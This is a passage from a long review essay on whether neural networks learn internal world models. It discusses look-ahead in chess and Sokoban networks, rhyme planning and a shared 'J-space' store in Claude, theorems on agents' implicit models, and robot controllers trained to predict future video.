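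A heuristic might explain some of this. A network that had learned to recognise a common type of knight sacrifice would also need to check the square where the rook gives mate. But Jenner and colleagues found other heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. They took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. Doing the same with heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to have a general way of working out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached, rather than a collection of memorised patterns.

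The evidence covers one sequence of moves in puzzles chosen for their difficulty. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several sequences, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that it does consider alternatives and represents moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' turns. Probes for the seventh move were much less accurate than those for earlier moves, though still better than on a random network, and the seventh move seems to be close to the limit.

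### Right answers that the last layers discard

The network may play a different move even when its look-ahead finds the right one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if each layer in turn were its last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the complete network did not. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

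Look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, the third move's square still had an unusually large influence, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The correct sequence involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network instead played a quiet move, which neither captures anything nor gives check.

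Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, which makes sense in most positions. To test this, they edited activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it put on the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved. The edit may therefore both let through answers the network had already found and make it bolder in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices.

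When the researchers ran the search that generates the network's training targets on these puzzles, its most frequent choice was the correct move 99.4% of the time, so a poorly chosen training objective does not explain the errors. They conclude that the network applies a preference from ordinary games to unusual positions where it does harm. The network therefore has both look-ahead and heuristics, and evidence of look-ahead is not enough to predict its move. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models, in which late layers override correct answers because of false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user.

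### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model can also choose a later word before it writes the words leading up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote any of the second, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

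The edits changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, so the stored word was guiding the words before it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. The finding is also weaker evidence for a dynamics model than the Sokoban or chess results, because a model can store a rhyme and write towards it without predicting how anything outside it would respond. A learned habit of picking the rhyme at the line break would be enough, and would satisfy two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, forming a plan and acting on it. There is no clear evidence that the model evaluates its candidates by predicting where they lead.

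### A world model recovered from choices

These studies each examined the insides of particular networks, whereas Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, prove a result about any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals, whatever is inside it. If an agent can pursue goals of up to *n* sequential steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, then its choices determine the environment's transition probabilities to within an error that shrinks as *n* grows or *δ* falls. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in one state leads to another given state. The proof includes a procedure that recovers these probabilities by giving the agent pairs of incompatible goals and recording which goal in each pair it pursues. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two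 actions, that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent observes the state fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. The result does not extend to agents that are competent only at goals they can reach with their next action, because their choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that going right from cell 1 works only 70% of the time. A researcher asks it to make ten attempts, returning to cell 1 after each, and lets it choose its goal, either at least *k* successes or fewer than *k*. Each goal requires a different first action, which reveals the robot's choice. For *k* = 7, the chance of at least seven successes is about 65%, so a competent robot chooses that goal. For *k* = 8, the chance of at least eight is about 38%, so it chooses fewer than eight. The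 switch between seven and eight suggests a success rate of around 70%, and asking about more attempts would give a more precise estimate.

The researcher did not have to know the success rate beforehand, because the information about slipping comes from the robot. This makes the procedure very different from decoding the robot's position from a kitchen clock, where all the information was in the researcher's table.

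But the robot need not contain the number 0.7 in any form it uses. Its controller could be an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history of events. A researcher could recover 0.7 from this table by asking the same questions, although no entry contains it and no part of the controller calculates with it. To make the robot act as if its wheels slipped more often, the researcher would have to change thousands of separate entries rather than one stored value. Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. This is true even of the table, but it does not follow that the agent represents the transitions internally and consults them when it acts. Li and colleagues rejected the tic-tac-toe table as a world model for much the same reason.

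No real network could hold such a table for an interesting environment. The network would have to reuse the same knowledge for many goals, and an internal dynamics model is an obvious way to do that. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the limited size of networks, which is not part of the theorem.

A network can also have internal predictions that the theorem does not cover. The Sokoban network has only one goal, and its world violates the theorem's assumption that every state can lead to every other, since a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model in this network. Bush and colleagues still found its plans by reading and editing its memory.

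## Whether a learned model is central or scattered

The Sokoban network's plans are hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that representations exist only for observers. His claim that there is no central model could still be right, because a network might contain many partial models and no common one. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg does not settle this, because it counts their sentiment neuron as a world model even if the neuron affects only the mood of the text that follows.

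According to Müller, Brooks really rejected central control. A system can have a central model without it, just as the cooks in a kitchen can all work from one board of orders without a head chef.

### One store, many users, consistent content

A central model requires one store of information, many parts of the network that use it, and contents that agree with each other. A network can meet any of these requirements without the others.

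Suppose the corridor robot's steering and speed both depend on its position. A probe can't show whether they share one record of position or use separate copies, because both copies would come from the same camera and would normally agree. A researcher can test this with an intervention, changing the record that affects the steering from cell 2 to cell 4 and watching the speed. If the speed changes to suit cell 4, the two functions share a record, or one record feeds the other. If the speed stays the same, the speed control has its own record. The edit has to change only the steering's record, because changing every trace of position in the network at once would have the same effect whether there was one shared record or ten separate ones.

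To test whether many parts of a network use the model, a researcher can make the same edit and count how many different outputs change to match it. Most studies of controllers have measured only one kind of output. Bush and colleagues, for example, checked whether the Sokoban agent, which could use its plan only to choose moves, took the other route.

Consistency means that an edit should carry over to related facts. If an edit changes a robot's represented location to cell 4, the robot should also represent the charging station as on its left and the wall as on its right. Andreas's edited language model failed this test when it treated Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple but left its information about Google unchanged. A shared store can also fail, since it can hold entries that contradict each other.

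### Spread out is not the same as scattered

A network with distributed representations may still have a central model. Brooks's robots spread their data over many small machines with separate jobs, whereas the corridor robot's two units both carried its position and the state of the lamp.

Imagine a network with two units that records whether a door is open and whether the battery is low. Let *d* be 1 if the door is open and *b* be 1 if the battery is low, and otherwise let them be 0. The activations are

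*z₁* = 2*d* + *b* and *z₂* = *d* + 2*b*.

An open door pushes the activations in the direction (2, 1), and a low battery pushes them in the direction (1, 2). The two directions overlap, and neither unit belongs to either fact. But any later part of the network can recover both facts exactly:

*d* = (2*z₁* − *z₂*)/3 and *b* = (2*z₂* − *z₁*)/3.

A researcher can also edit one fact without changing the other. With the door closed and the battery low, the activations are (1, 2). Adding (2, 1) gives (3, 3), which decodes as an open door and a battery that is still low. Steering, speed control and a warning light could all use these activations, so the model could be central even though it is completely distributed. Another network might have one easily understood unit for the door in its steering circuit and another in its speed circuit, which would make its model scattered.

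Many researchers think that large networks store more facts than they have units, an idea known as *superposition*. Different combinations of facts can then produce the same activations. If a lit lamp in the corridor added 3 to both units, the activations (3, 3) could mean that the lamp was on, or that the door was open and the battery low. The code still works if only a few facts are active at a time, because the ambiguous combinations are then rare.

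### Whether there are separate facts to store

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage. They started from ordinary talk about beliefs, in which a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. In such talk, if either of two beliefs could have led to an action, there is also a fact about which one did.

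They then trained a small network to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. Every answer drew on the same small set of weights, and no part of the network stored any particular sentence. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights differed from the first network's throughout. They thought it made no sense to ask which stored sentence had produced an answer. They concluded that if the mind works like these networks, then beliefs as ordinarily understood do not exist. A network of this kind could hardly have a central store of facts, because it would not store facts separately.

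The two-unit network shows a gap in this argument. Both units record both facts, yet each fact has its own direction, and a researcher can change one without changing the other. The same is true of real networks. When Nanda and colleagues added a single direction to the Othello network's activations, the recorded owner of one disc changed, and the predicted moves changed to match.

That edit changed only what the network encoded about one game. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon were concerned with what a network stores in its weights and retains between inputs. They considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation, but objected that beliefs outlast such patterns. The edits therefore answer their argument only for state models. They do not show that long-term knowledge, such as the fact that dogs have fur, can be separated in the same way.

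### Local models and fractured ones

A network can have separate, editable facts and still lack a general model. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two language models, BART and T5, on short texts that described changes to a set of objects, such as a person pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Linear probes could often read a beaker's current contents from the activations, mostly at the words that first introduced that beaker. When the researchers replaced the activations at those words with activations from a text in which someone had emptied the beaker, the model tended to continue the story as if the beaker were empty.

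This is a local world model of the kind that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected. It has one record per object, attached to particular words, and is useless for the next story. But a model that covers very little can still be central within its limits. If the network used the same record to answer every question about the second beaker, it would have one shared model of that story. The experiment tested only how the network continued the story, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

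*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence of scattering. Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting the colour there. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site bred new ones by varying the networks behind them. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures. Every unit in these networks has a value at every point, so each unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture.

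The two kinds of network drew nearly identical skulls but represented them very differently. In the evolved network, the units corresponded to sensible aspects of the image, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The conventionally trained network built its skull from disconnected pieces, and changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated features. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information that belongs together, such as the symmetry of a face, is split into separate pieces, and entangled because unrelated aspects affect each other. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, which would make it harder for them to generalise and learn new things.

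The comparison shows that a correct output does not guarantee a unified model. It is weaker evidence about networks that perform many tasks, because Zhang and colleagues' theory implies that a network with only one task gains nothing by forming a shared representation, and drawing one skull is a very narrow task. Examining one unit or weight at a time can also make an orderly code look messy. In the two-unit network, both units respond to both facts, and the facts can be separated only by combining the units in the right way. Kumar and colleagues address a version of this problem, vector rotation, in an appendix.

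### A shared store in Claude

The best evidence for a shared store comes from a much larger network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, but a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, and people can report this information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

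Their method starts from what the model might say. Let *h* be the activations at one layer and one position in a text. A small change to *h* alters the activations in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. A table of these effects, showing how much each final activation changes for a small change in each earlier one, is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 texts to obtain a single table, *J*, for each layer. The model's own output weights, *W*, turn final activations into scores for words. Each row of

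*WJ*

is therefore a direction in the earlier layer that makes the model more likely, on average, to say a particular word now or later. (Strictly, there is one direction for each token, which may be only part of a word.) The averaging matters because it removes effects that depend on one particular text.

There are more of these directions than units, so they overlap. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as everything that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. In the early layers it contains almost nothing meaningful, and in the last few it mostly reflects the next word. In the middle layers, it often contains words that appear in neither the input nor the output. For example, "spider" appears when the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that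 spins webs is".

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. In the two-unit network, the same operation on the door and the battery would turn (2, 1) into (1, 2). After the swap, Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

The model might also have represented the spider outside the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the J-space method, by averaging activations over prompts that involved it. They split each representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately. The table covers two tasks. In one, the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it. In the other, it answers questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as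 the spider.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest words | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part outside the J-space typically made up at least 85% of each representation, but it had little effect on the answers unless it could first change the J-space. Any second record outside the J-space therefore seems to matter little for these tasks.

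To test whether many computations use the same representation, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space while the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap correctly changed all three answers. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or its code for them doesn't correspond to the words for them.

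The weights also fit the idea of a shared store. In the middle layers, the next block of units amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads specialised in copying J-space content from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

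### What bypasses the J-space

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on this store. In one experiment, Claude read passages in Spanish and other languages while the researchers replaced the J-space direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, Claude said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still detect an inserted French sentence.

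The model therefore held its information about the passage in more than one place. Its answers followed the record of the language that the swap had changed, while its writing followed information that the swap had left alone. Without the swap, nobody would have noticed the separation, because both sources would have indicated Spanish.

The result also bears on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's question of which belief produced an action. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the J-space whether the model was naming the language, answering questions that depended on it, continuing the text or looking for a foreign sentence. The swap showed that this record determined the answers only in the first two cases.

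A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires some count of characters. During this task, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear there, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

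Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Even when they did this over a wide range of layers, the model classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a text about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and analogies became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance in mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held some of the information it would otherwise have kept in J-space.

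### Objections to calling it a workspace

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three assessments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, are enthusiastic but point out that the J-space has no units of its own, whereas their theory predicts dedicated neurons in the brain. This difference matters for neuroscience, though the two-unit network suggests that a shared store doesn't need separate units.

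They also wanted evidence that information enters the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory says it does in the brain. In response, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were close to the activations for one country or the other. This is some evidence for consistent content, since the later layers tend to represent one reading instead of both.

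Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, doubt that the J-space is a single thing. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But these representations might influence the rest of the network through many unrelated mechanisms, with one group useful for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The method selects directions with large effects on future words, so their wide influence is less surprising than it seems. The reviewers consider the specialised attention heads the right kind of evidence for a unified store, but inconclusive, because the published scores are averages and each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

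Nanda, who co-wrote the linear-probe study of Othello, repeated parts of the work with colleagues on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the core claims confirmed, but his results were mixed. Swaps between languages worked, but swaps of items the model had chosen had a weak effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that the code for France is partly a general "Frenchness" that also points to Paris. If so, the swap could change the answer without any intermediate step. In Claude, swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which makes this explanation less likely there. But the experiments with intermediate steps are some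 of the best evidence for a shared store, and so far they are convincing only in Anthropic's models.

The swaps also have the weakness of a broad edit, because Gurnee and colleagues usually made them at every position in the text and across many layers. A transformer has a separate set of activations at each position, so each swap may have changed dozens of copies of the same content at once. The results therefore point to something closer to a common code that many parts of the network read and write than to a single central record. The attention heads that copy J-space content help connect the copies, and the drop in reports without these heads suggests that the connection matters.

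Even a true shared store would not necessarily be a model of the world. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method reads the J-space as a collection of separate words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but not how they relate to each other. The Othello network's board representation is much less widely useful, but it records which disc is on which square.

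## What a separately trained world model adds

The networks in the earlier sections formed whatever world models they have as a by-product of training for something else. Engineers can also train part of a controller specifically to predict what will happen next. If such controllers do much better than ones trained only to act, the claim that nobody needs to design a world model looks weaker, though how much weaker depends on what counts as design.

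### What "designed" can mean

An engineer can design a model by choosing its state variables by hand. For the robot in the four-cell corridor, an engineer might choose a cell number and a lamp setting, then write a program that extracts both from the camera image. Shakey's logical sentences were a model of this kind, the kind Brooks attacked. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) say in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* that robots built from separate parts for perception, planning and control still work well when engineers can specify the task and surroundings accurately. Engineers can test and replace each part separately, and faults are easier to find. But hand-made descriptions tend to fail in new conditions, and each part passes its errors on to the next.

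An engineer can instead train part of the network specifically to predict. This module takes the current activations and an action, and outputs predicted activations for the next step. Training determines what the activations represent, so the engineer doesn't decide whether any of them should stand for the cell number. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* argues that such a module is reusable, because how the world responds to actions does not depend on the robot's goal. With a new goal, the robot could keep the module and learn only how to use it.

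A third option is to leave the controller as it is and give it an extra task during training. As well as copying the right actions, it has to predict the coming camera images, so training reduces

*L* = *L*(actions) + *λL*(prediction),

where the two terms measure the errors and *λ* sets how much the prediction errors count. The engineer has chosen what the network should predict, but not how it should represent the world. After training, the robot can act without predicting anything.

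Brooks's complaint that researchers did the abstraction themselves does not apply to a module or an extra task whose content is learned. His objection to central models might still apply to the module if many parts of the system use it.

### Controllers that also predict

A vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA maps what the robot has seen, *o*, and an instruction, *ℓ*, to a short series of movements, *a*. A *world-action model* takes the same inputs but also predicts future observations, *o′*. In Lu and colleagues' definitions, the two are

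*a* = *f*(*o*, *ℓ*) and (*o′*, *a*) = *f*(*o*, *ℓ*).

Vision-language-action models tend to build on networks trained on still images and text, and many recent world-action models build on video generators. Both then train on recorded robot demonstrations. The vision-language-action model learns only to reproduce the movements, while the world-action model also learns to predict what the camera recorded next.

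When the robot is running, some world-action models generate a video of the future and the movements together. Others generate the video first and then work out which movements would produce it, so that the probability of a future and a series of movements is

*p*(*o′* | *o*, *ℓ*) × *p*(*a* | *o*, *o′*).

When such a robot is asked to put a mug in the sink, it generates a video of its arm doing so, then infers the motor commands. By contrast, the dynamics models defined earlier predict the result of any given action. The robot's video comes before the action, so it cannot show what would happen if the robot tried something else. Lu and colleagues describe video generators as "visual predictive planners rather than explicit dynamics models".

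### Prediction in training and prediction at run time

A world-action model might do better because predicting improves what the network learns, or because the robot looks at a predicted future before it moves. To separate these effects, *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests four versions of one six-billion-parameter controller on RoboTwin, a simulation with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and LIBERO, a simulation with 40 tasks.

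| Version | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict, acts without predicting | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Trained to predict, generates video and then movements | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Trained to predict, generates video and movements together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Not trained to predict | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training on prediction raised success by eight percentage points on RoboTwin and four on LIBERO. Generating a video first made little further difference on average, and it increased the time needed to choose a series of movements from 190 to 810 milliseconds. Its effect was larger on some individual tasks. In uncluttered scenes, it lowered success at pressing a stapler from 90% to 50% but raised success at moving a stapler onto a pad from 77% to 89%.

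Training to predict made a much larger difference when a real robot had to fold towels. The version without this training succeeded only 10% of the time, far less often than the others. But the best controller on this task was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that had already trained on a large amount of other robot data. Without that earlier training, π0.5 did much worse than the versions trained to predict. It therefore seems that either training to predict or more robot data can make up for a lack of the other.

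These results have two limits. All four versions started from a network that already generated video, so the comparison measures only the benefit of continuing to predict while learning to act. Without the prediction task, training on movements may have overwritten some of what the network had learned from video. Also, although RoboTwin varies its scenes at random, the test scenes were fairly familiar because 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from scenes varied in the same way.

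### Unfamiliar surroundings

Using a predicted future can matter much more in places unlike the training data. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained the direct version and the version that generates video first on DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of a robot arm in 564 real scenes. They tested both in new environments. In simulation, the direct version succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first version in 96.7%. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the direct version placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. It also sometimes picked up objects not named in the instruction.

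Chance cannot explain a gap this large, even with only 20 trials per task in each setting. How far the gap generalises is less clear. The same researchers also trained controllers on LIBERO, then tested them with changed objects, starting positions, wording or goals. When both versions learned in two stages, video first and actions second, the direct version succeeded in 51.3% of trials and the version with generated video in 54.4%. The direct version may also have learned unusually badly from DROID. π0.5, which also acts without generating a future, scored 65.0% on the simulated tasks where the direct version scored 9.2%.

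Kapoor and colleagues also found that the robot can get nearly all of the benefit without finishing the video. A video generator of this type starts from random noise, *z₁*, and changes it in many small steps into a picture of the future, *z₀*. Each pattern of noise leads to one particular future, but the first step normally reveals little about which. In a simple version of the method, the network learns to predict the difference *z₁* − *z₀*. At the start it has only the noise, and in training the noise was chosen independently of the future. Its best prediction is therefore

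*z₁* − (the average of all plausible futures),

and jumping straight to the end gives that average. If the arm might grasp a pair of tongs at the hinge or around the arms, the average shows neither grasp clearly.

Kapoor and colleagues trained the network to go from noise to a future, or from a future back to its noise, in one step. For each demonstration, they ran the network backwards from the recorded future to find its noise, then ran it one step forward and trained the controller on the activations from that step. This ensured that the activations and the movements belonged to the same future. With randomly chosen noise, the controller might have received activations for one grasp while learning the movements for another.

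In use, the robot picks random noise and runs the video network once. It succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, with about a sixth of the latency of generating the video. So a robot can base its movements on a specific future without generating images of it, and it is no longer clear whether to call this a rollout or an implicit prediction.

### How much the predictions themselves contribute

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) adds a prediction module to a vision-language-action model and then removes parts of it. The module predicts summaries of future camera images instead of the images themselves. The harder test was LIBERO-Plus, which changes aspects of the LIBERO tasks such as camera angle, lighting and layout. The model had no further training for this test.

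The complete controller succeeded in 72.7% of these trials. When the researchers trained it without the prediction objective, success fell to 67.6%. When they kept the objective but blocked the part that chooses movements from using the predictions, success fell to 69.8%. Both effects were smaller on the original tasks. In a matched comparison without extra video training, adding the module raised success from 65.5% to 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% on LIBERO. The researchers repeated the evaluations with three random seeds, but this provides little evidence of how much the results would vary if they retrained the controllers. The module added 0.9 billion parameters and about 70 milliseconds per decision.

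They also hid the predictions from the finished controller at run time. Success on LIBERO fell from 97.4% to 93.1%, whereas a controller trained without them reached 96.9%. The 4.3-point drop mostly shows that the controller had come to rely on its predictions, and training without them could have made up for most of their contribution. The same caution applies to experiments that erase part of a network's implicit model, since a network trained without that part might have found another way to do the task.

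A network's prediction target may matter more than whether it predicts at all. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a controller access to the activations that a video network computes for future moments, without generating any video. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%. They also trained the network to match a short code from a separate network that represented what had changed between the current picture and a later one. This alone raised success only to 54.8%, but the two together reached 76.7%. A video of the future includes shadows and background as well as the robot's effects on objects, and the code probably helped by making the network focus on those effects.

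Another approach is to attach an already trained world-action model to an existing controller, as *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does. The controller receives the model's predictions about the scene and its suggested movements, and the attached model stays fixed during training. The success rate rose from 80.5% to 84.7% on LIBERO-Plus and from 54.0% to 65.5% on RoboCasa, a simulation of kitchen tasks. However, the attached model alone did better than the combination on RoboCasa, scoring 67.1%. On LIBERO-Plus tasks that changed the robot's starting state, the combination scored 60.6%, between the attached model's 51.0% and the original controller's 67.9%. One might expect scores like these from mixing the advice of two controllers, so they are weak evidence that foresight caused the improvement.

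### High reward with poor rollouts

None of these comparisons checked whether the predictions were correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did so for systems with a dedicated transition module, using the transition equation from the earlier section on definitions. They tested three:

- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards.
- TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations.
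- LeWM learns only to predict its own future activations, and a separate planner then uses those predictions to choose actions.

The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks. In Pendulum, the controller must swing a pendulum upright. In CartPole, it must do the same with a pole hinged to a cart, by pushing the cart. In Reacher, it must move a two-jointed arm to a target. The researchers trained each system four times on each task with camera images, and four times with the true positions and velocities.

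To measure what they call *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), they recorded 1,000 episodes of mostly random actions on each task. They gave a system the start of an episode and the recorded actions, and let it predict *H* steps ahead with no further observations. They then compared its predicted activations, *ẑ*, with the activations, *z*, that it computed from what had really happened:

LRC(*H*) = *R*²(*z*, *ẑ*) after *H* steps.

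A perfect model would score 100% at every distance. The table shows some of the CartPole results.

| System and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and the true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and the true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

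TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were fairly good or almost worthless. LeWM predicted much better with an image than TD-MPC2 did, but failed the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over 30 steps was not enough for LeWM's planner. LeWM had no other way to choose actions.

They suggest two reasons why DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could do well despite poor rollouts. The first is that training for reward allows shortcuts that work only for one task. The second is that the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future reward might contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the module. Another likely reason is that the controllers receive a new observation at every step, but get none during the test. A controller that observes the pole at every step has less need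 to predict where it will be 30 steps later, which is close to Brooks's point about sensing the world often enough.

The choice of test data may also have lowered the scores. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 collect their training data largely through their own attempts at the task, so random actions could put them in situations that are rare in that data. Their predictions may be better along the paths they normally take, but that would be little help to anyone who wanted to use the module to predict the effects of unusual actions.

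### Missing velocities

To find out what was wrong, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained non-linear probes to read the physical state from the activations. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of probes trained on shuffled answers. Errors were usually between 0% and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. Systems trained on images were particularly bad at velocities, which a single image does not show.

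When TD-MPC2 received three images at a time, adding the true velocities raised its consistency at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8%. DreamerV3 did not benefit, perhaps because of how its design uses new inputs. Even for TD-MPC2, a gap remained between training on images and training on the true state.

Part of the remaining problem seems to be how the state is encoded. LeWM received the full CartPole state after up to three layers of reversible scrambling, which lost no information. It could solve the task with no scrambling or one layer, but not with two. So an input can contain everything a model needs and still be too scrambled for the model to learn to use.

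According to the study's abstract, none of these systems solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. That seems too strong, because LeWM came very close when it had the true state. The discussion section more carefully presents the results as counterexamples from simple, predictable worlds, not as evidence that every such model fails. The counterexamples still show that a module labelled "world model" can fail the test that sceptics apply to implicit world models. TD-MPC2 has a prediction component, but its predictions from images were poor. Changing the plans in the Sokoban network's memory redirected the agent, even though that network has no such component.

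### LeCun, Brooks and direct control

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known advocate of dedicated predictive models. In *A Step Toward World Models*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) associate his approach with predicting abstract states of the world and reproduce his design for an agent. One part of the agent proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. The model has to predict the effects of actions the agent has not taken, which a video generated before the action cannot show.

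The experiments give LeCun's view some support. LeWM, which he co-developed, had the most accurate rollouts of the three systems on CartPole. The summaries that *PLaW-VLA* predicts come from V-JEPA 2, another model he worked on, which learned by predicting abstract features of video. Replacing these summaries with features designed for reconstructing images lowered success on LIBERO-Plus from 72.7% to 70.9%. But LeWM also failed at control from images, and none of these studies tested the main advantage of a separate model, which is that it can be used for new goals. The nearest test is the LIBERO tasks with changed goals, where even the controller that generated video before acting succeeded in only about 24% of trials.

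The case for direct controllers is that they learn from large amounts of robot data without having to predict everything a camera records, can draw on what their networks learned from images and text on the web, and act quickly. The towel-folding result is the best evidence for them here. Lu and colleagues object that most direct controllers merely react, so they may choose a movement that looks right but makes a later step impossible. That is a real risk, though the chess and Sokoban networks show that a network trained without a predictor can sometimes learn to look ahead. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues would not exclude vision-language-action models from world modelling, but they think that relying on them alone often limits long-term prediction.

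Brooks's recent complaint that video lacks data on touch and force applies to both camps. Adding a world model would not supply that data if the model predicts only camera images or summaries of them, as the robot models compared here do. A generated video might show a gripper closing on a pair of tongs, but not how hard it should squeeze. Brooks also considers front ends important, so he is not now calling for robots with nothing designed by hand. An engineer who follows his advice would put more work into a robot's sensors and the form of their data, and could still leave the model of the world to training.

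## What the answer changes for predicting and inspecting agents

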